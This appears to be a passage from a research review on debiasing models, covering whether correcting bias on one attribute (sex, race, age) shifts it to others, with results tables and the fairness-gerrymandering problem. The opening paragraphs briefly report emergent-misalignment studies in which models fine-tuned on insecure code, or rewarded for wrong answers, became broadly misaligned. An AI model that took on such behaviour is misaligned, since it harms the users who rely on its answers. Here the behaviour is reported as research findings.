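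The format of the training examples also affects how far their effects spread. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same training content as either advice or code, and changing the format alone reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In the political experiments, training on economics answers in a friendly assistant's tone affected other subjects less than training on the same answers in academic prose. These results strengthen the suspicion that gender training on BBQ spread partly because BBQ's questions about every attribute share one format. Researchers could test this by training a model on BBQ's gender questions and then asking it about religion in a different format.

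In the insecure-code experiments, stating a legitimate reason for the code prevented misbehaviour on standard questions. It is unclear whether stating reasons would also make good behaviour spread further. Raj and colleagues taught debiasing techniques that include explicit reasoning, but their gender-only experiment had no version without the reasoning for comparison.

Emergent misalignment can arise without training a model to copy bad answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers. For debiasing, Xu and colleagues compared two methods directly and found that the effects of gender training spread further with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

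The amount of training has less predictable effects. Fifty examples were enough to shift GPT-4.1's politics, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee a narrow effect. With code-like prompts, GPT-4.1's misalignment rose from 31.2% to 43.3% as the share of insecure code in its training went from 20% to 90%. But on some questions, GPT-4o's misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. If debiasing behaves similarly, one amount of training against gender bias could improve answers about religion and a larger amount could make them worse, so testing only one amount may be misleading.

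## Whether correcting several attributes together prevents the shift

If a model contains a fixed amount of bias, reducing it on one attribute must increase it on another, and correcting every attribute at once should fail. If bias shifts instead because the training objective leaves some attributes out, adding them should remove most of the harm. Experiments on classifiers mostly support the second explanation, but they also show that including an attribute doesn't guarantee fairness on it.

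### Both shortcuts labelled

In the UrbanCars experiment, correcting for the background alone made the network worse on images with an unusual object. Li and colleagues also gave group DRO the labels for both shortcuts, so that it compared all eight combinations of car, background and object. A network that relies on the object does badly in some of those groups, and the training corrects that reliance. The background gap fell from 15.3 to 10.9 points and the object gap from 11.2 to 3.6.

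The gaps narrow partly because accuracy is lower on ordinary images, the baseline they are measured from. The table therefore shows accuracy, calculated from the published gaps. The method in the last row uses no labels for the shortcuts.

| Training | Mix as in training | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
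| Domain-independent training | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

With both background and object labels, group DRO greatly improved accuracy on images where both cues mislead, and accuracy on the other two kinds of unusual image stayed about the same. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 6 points. With only the background labels, accuracy on images with an unusual object had dropped to about 69%.

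The penalty was much larger for subsampling, because it discards images until all groups are equally common. The rarest combination makes up 0.25% of each class, so balancing all four combinations keeps only 1% of the training images. Balancing one shortcut keeps 10%, and balancing three of the same strength would keep 0.1%.

### A separate final layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble for this problem. Its users need to know what the shortcuts are, but not which images contain them. For each shortcut, the researchers make altered copies of the training images. On UrbanCars they swap backgrounds or objects between urban and country cars, and on ImageNet they add watermarks, change textures or replace backgrounds.

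Training one classifier on all the copies together can backfire, because an alteration aimed at one shortcut may strengthen another. Changing the texture of a picture, for example, can make a watermark stand out more. The method therefore trains a separate final layer on each kind of copy and one on the unaltered images, all using the same internal features. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles, and its estimates determine how much each final layer counts:

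$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

Here $z_d(x)$ are the scores that the final layer for alteration $d$ gives each possible label, and $P(d \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that image $x$ resembles that alteration. If that probability is 80% for texture changes, the scores from the layer trained on texture changes get 80% of the weight in the final score.

On UrbanCars, the background gap fell to 2.1 points and the object gap to 2.7, with almost no loss on ordinary images. The swapped images closely resemble the test images, so these results are what a developer can achieve when they know exactly which cues to vary. On ImageNet, where the shortcuts arose naturally, all five measures of reliance on watermark, texture and background improved, though some only slightly. The accuracy loss from an added watermark fell from 25.4 to 6.2 points. The loss was 17.8 points when the final layers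 were simply averaged instead of combined using the estimated weights.

### Sex and race in one correction

Chen and colleagues compared eleven debiasing methods in the broadest test of joint correction for social attributes. They applied each method to both protected attributes in a dataset at once, in 60 scenarios per method, and measured the largest gap between any two of the four combined groups. The table shows these results alongside the harm each method did when it corrected only one attribute.

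| Method | Correcting one: large harm to the other | Correcting both: smaller gap between combined groups |
|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 4.2% | 98.3% |
| FairMask | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Reweighting | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Equalized odds processing | 3.3% | 85.0% |
| Prejudice remover | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Disparate impact remover | 1.7% | 68.3% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 4.2% | 61.7% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 63.3% | 56.7% |
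| Adversarial debiasing | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Meta fair classifier | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| Reject option classification | 68.3% | 6.7% |

Correcting several attributes together can work, so these models don't contain a fixed amount of bias. But it worked best with methods that had done little harm in the first place. The six methods with low rates of harm improved fairness across combined groups in 83% of scenarios on average, compared with 41% for the other five. Prejudice remover is the main exception. A developer whose method makes bias worse on a second attribute may therefore do better to switch methods than to add that attribute to the correction. For some methods, switching is the only option. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* reports that FairGenerate, which more than doubled the gap on the attribute it left out, has no version for several attributes.

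The successful methods also left most of the unfairness in place. MAAT, which combines a model trained for performance with models trained for fairness on each attribute, reduced the largest gap by 29% to 32%, depending on the measure. FairMask, which replaces people's recorded attributes with ones predicted from their other data, reduced it by 22% to 35%.

Correcting two attributes reduced accuracy only slightly more than correcting one (2.4% compared with 2.1%), but the loss in F1 doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds. The researchers averaged F1 over favourable and unfavourable outcomes, so the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. In one health-care dataset, only 16.8% of people have the favourable label, so a model that never predicted it would still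 be 83.2% accurate. Most of the extra F1 loss comes from prejudice remover, whose F1 fell by 10.4% when it corrected both attributes. Without that method, the average F1 loss rises only from about 0.6% to 0.9%.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen and colleagues tested joint correction on 12 tasks with several attributes. The methods tended to lower the rate of favourable decisions for the most privileged combined group and raise it for the least privileged. Earlier work on images and text had found a worse pattern, in which the most privileged group lost and the least privileged gained nothing.

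### Correcting one attribute after another

Developers often discover biases one at a time and may want to correct them as they find them. Chen and colleagues avoided correcting them in sequence because they expected each correction to undo the previous one. For example, after reweighting balances the sexes, new weights chosen to balance race can upset that balance.

Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, tested the two approaches on health records. They trained logistic regression models to predict which patients would fail to complete addiction treatment and which sepsis patients would die. They adjusted the models to treat the sexes, or white and non-white patients, more equally. When correcting a second attribute, they penalized any change to performance or to the fairness already achieved on the first. The table shows the average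 difference between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, in percentage points.

| Correction | Addiction: race | Addiction: sex | Sepsis: race | Sepsis: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 | 5.74 | 7.53 | 3.51 |
| Race only | 2.26 | 6.07 | 2.15 | 3.88 |
| Sex only | 5.96 | 2.58 | 8.41 | 1.43 |
| Race, then sex | 2.50 | 3.80 | 2.81 | 2.58 |
| Sex, then race | 3.70 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
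| Both at once | 2.74 | 3.46 | 3.07 | 1.95 |

Correcting one attribute slightly widened the gap on the other in all four cases, and every way of correcting both narrowed both gaps. If the first step of a sequence gave the same result as correcting that attribute alone, the second step undid between 8% and 31% of the improvement. (For sepsis, another table in the paper gives 2.65 for race and 3.12 for sex when correcting both at once. Those figures are also below the starting values.)

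The dataset is too small to support the comparison between strategies, though. Only 183 non-white patients failed to complete addiction treatment, so the fifth of the data used for testing contains about 37 of them. Changing the prediction for one of those patients moves the race figure by about 1.4 points, which is more than the difference between any two of the joint strategies.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDebias*, ran a larger test on BERT, which they trained to detect hate speech in 23,276 tweets. They corrected for the age, gender, country and ethnicity of the people who wrote the tweets, either together or one at a time, and averaged the one-at-a-time results over all 24 possible orders. They measured bias as the average difference in false alarms between groups. The most successful correction, which trains the model to withstand small harmful changes to its input, brought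 this score to 4.37 when applied to all four attributes together and 5.90 when applied to them one at a time.

Training in stages explains part of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that later steps undo earlier ones. Without any correction, the score was 5.58 after joint training and 6.17 after training in stages. From those starting points, the correction lowered the score by 1.21 points in joint training and 0.27 in staged training. Two of the other three corrections increased bias even when applied jointly.

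The researchers also checked directly whether later corrections undid earlier ones. For five training methods designed to preserve earlier learning, they compared the bias on each attribute just after its own correction with the bias at the end of training. On average, bias on the earlier attributes stayed the same with one method and fell with the other four. The researchers don't report this comparison for plain sequential training, where undoing is most likely.

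Their own method retrains the model on the 5% to 10% of examples from earlier stages that it finds hardest, and penalizes changes to its internal representations. With one type of correction, this brought the score down to 4.36, as good as the best joint result, but accuracy was 83.9% compared with 86.8%. With the correction that had worked best jointly, the score stayed at 5.94.

Editing may preserve earlier corrections better than retraining. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) applied its method, FAST, to several sets of stereotypes in turn, and the stereotype scores from earlier stages stayed steady. When Cheng and colleagues corrected word embeddings in sequence, an earlier correction made the later one useless.

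### Newer language models

Correcting several attributes together can still worsen bias on one of them. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro 7B, a model that handles both text and images, on data balanced for gender, race and age. They then had it label photographs with concepts such as "good student" and measured how far each group's share of the photographs given a label departed from its true share, with 0 as the ideal. Bias fell from 0.22 to 0.04 on gender and from 0.25 to 0.04 on race, but rose from 0.40 to 0.44 on age. Fine-tuning the model instead to suppress a bias component shared by all three attributes reduced bias on each, to 0.14 for gender, 0.19 for race and 0.21 for age, though the reductions for gender and race were much smaller than with balanced data.

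For chat models, the evidence doesn't yet show that training on several attributes together is better than training on one, since training on gender alone worked about as well in *BiasFreeBench*. A direct test would repeat the gender training of Paraschou and colleagues with questions about physical appearance added. If the decline on ambiguous questions about appearance disappeared, the likely cause would be that the original training left appearance out.

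### Fair on each attribute, unfair to combinations

A model can accept men and women at the same rate, and black and white people at the same rate, and still be very unfair. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for a loan, and the bank accepts only the black men and the white women. It accepts half the applicants of each sex and each race, but rejects every black woman and every white man.

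| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | |

The sex gap and the race gap can both be zero while the gap between black men and black women is 100 points. An objective that adds a penalty for sex to a penalty for race can't detect this kind of unfairness. Wang and Yang used such an objective and report no results for combined groups. Group DRO with both labels takes the combinations into account, as does the measure Chen and colleagues used for joint correction.

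Networks can learn such patterns by themselves. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) turned some corners white in pictures of handwritten digits. They divided the digits into two groups and made each white corner equally common in both, but 80% of the images with one specific pair of white corners belonged to the same group. A network trained on these images predicted that group for 99% of the images with that pair. Measuring one corner at a time showed no change from the training data.

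Bias amplification is when a model exaggerates patterns in its training data. Zhao and colleagues measured it in real photographs for gender and the objects or activities shown, so their "attributes" aren't social ones such as race or religion. In one collection, men outnumber women both in pictures of unloading and in pictures taken indoors, but women outnumber men in pictures of unloading indoors, often with laundry or dishes.

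One method selects training images to weaken the link between gender and single objects. When it was tested on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, amplification for single objects fell from 0.6 to 0.3 points, while the measure that includes combinations rose from 14.5 to 17.2. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the first averages signed changes, so opposite errors cancel, and the second averages their sizes. The fall in the first could therefore reflect more cancellation and no real improvement. On another collection, however, the same method cut the second measure from 37.5 to 16.2.

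In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) found that differences between groups of intensive-care patients remained after joint balancing. They retrained the last part of a model that predicts deaths, using equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The false-alarm rate was 20.6% for white patients as a whole, but ranged from 15.3% to 23.0% across four large subgroups. With several hundred survivors in each subgroup, chance is unlikely to explain a range that wide. The share of deaths the model correctly predicted also varied, from 68.3% to 78.2%, but with only 41 to 101 deaths per subgroup, chance alone could easily produce that spread.

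*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) also reports larger gaps between combined groups than between single ones in predictions of bleeding and stroke. Only the size of the difference is informative. The rate for women is an average of the rates for white and non-white women, and the same is true for men, so the gap between the best-off and worst-off combinations of race and sex can never be smaller than the gap between the sexes.

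### More attributes, smaller groups

Combining $d$ attributes of two values each gives $2^d$ groups. The table is for 10,000 people divided evenly among these groups, with a model that gives everyone the same 50% chance of a favourable decision. The last column shows roughly how large a gap between the best-off and worst-off groups would appear by chance.

| Attributes | Combined groups | People per group | Standard error of a group's rate, in points | Largest gap expected by chance, in points |
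|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 9 | 512 | 20 | 11 | 65 |

With the nine attributes in BBQ, the largest gap carries almost no information about the model, and training to reduce it would mostly mean fitting noise.

Real groups are also unequal in size. In the test data of Al Noman and colleagues, three attributes produce 30 combinations with between 9 and 817 patients each, and half of these combinations include five deaths or fewer. The model identified 17 of 18 deaths among black women with Medicare and two of five among black women in the "other" insurance category. The 95% confidence intervals for those shares, about 74% to 99% and 12% to 77%, overlap.

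Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by weighting each group's gap by its size. For a group $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the difference between its rate of favourable decisions and the overall rate. A model is fair to within $\gamma$ if

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every group } g$$

When gaps are weighted by group size, a group that makes up 1% of the population and does 30 points worse than average counts for only 0.3 points. This weighting keeps noise in tiny groups from dominating the result, but it also allows severe unfairness to small minorities.

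Finding the worst-treated group is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is as hard as a standard learning problem that is not expected to have an efficient general solution. Because ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, the researchers turned the search into a repeated game. In each round, an "auditor" looks for the group with the largest weighted gap, and a "learner" trains a classifier that reduces the gaps found so far. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the resulting classifier had roughly equal false-alarm rates across all groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define, and still made useful predictions.

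### Attributes nobody has listed

The auditor can search only the attributes in its data. If a bank doesn't record disability, no combination of sex, race and age will reliably identify disabled applicants. Last Layer Ensemble has the same limitation, because somebody has to know about a shortcut before they can alter it.

Li and colleagues cite a proof that no method can remove unknown shortcuts without some assumption about them. If a background and a car's shape match the label equally often, nothing in the images or labels shows which one the developer meant the network to use. One method, Just Train Twice, assumes that networks learn shortcuts early, and on UrbanCars it caught only one of the dataset's two shortcuts.

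For social attributes, the corresponding assumption is that biases have something in common. Lin and colleagues relied on this assumption when they tested their shared component on socioeconomic status. Fine-tuning Janus to suppress the component worked better than removing it directly, and cut the difference between descriptions from 0.35 to 0.28. Prompts designed to balance each attribute cut it to 0.11. The general correction therefore achieved about 30% of the reduction that the prompts did, though the prompts required someone to name the attribute first.
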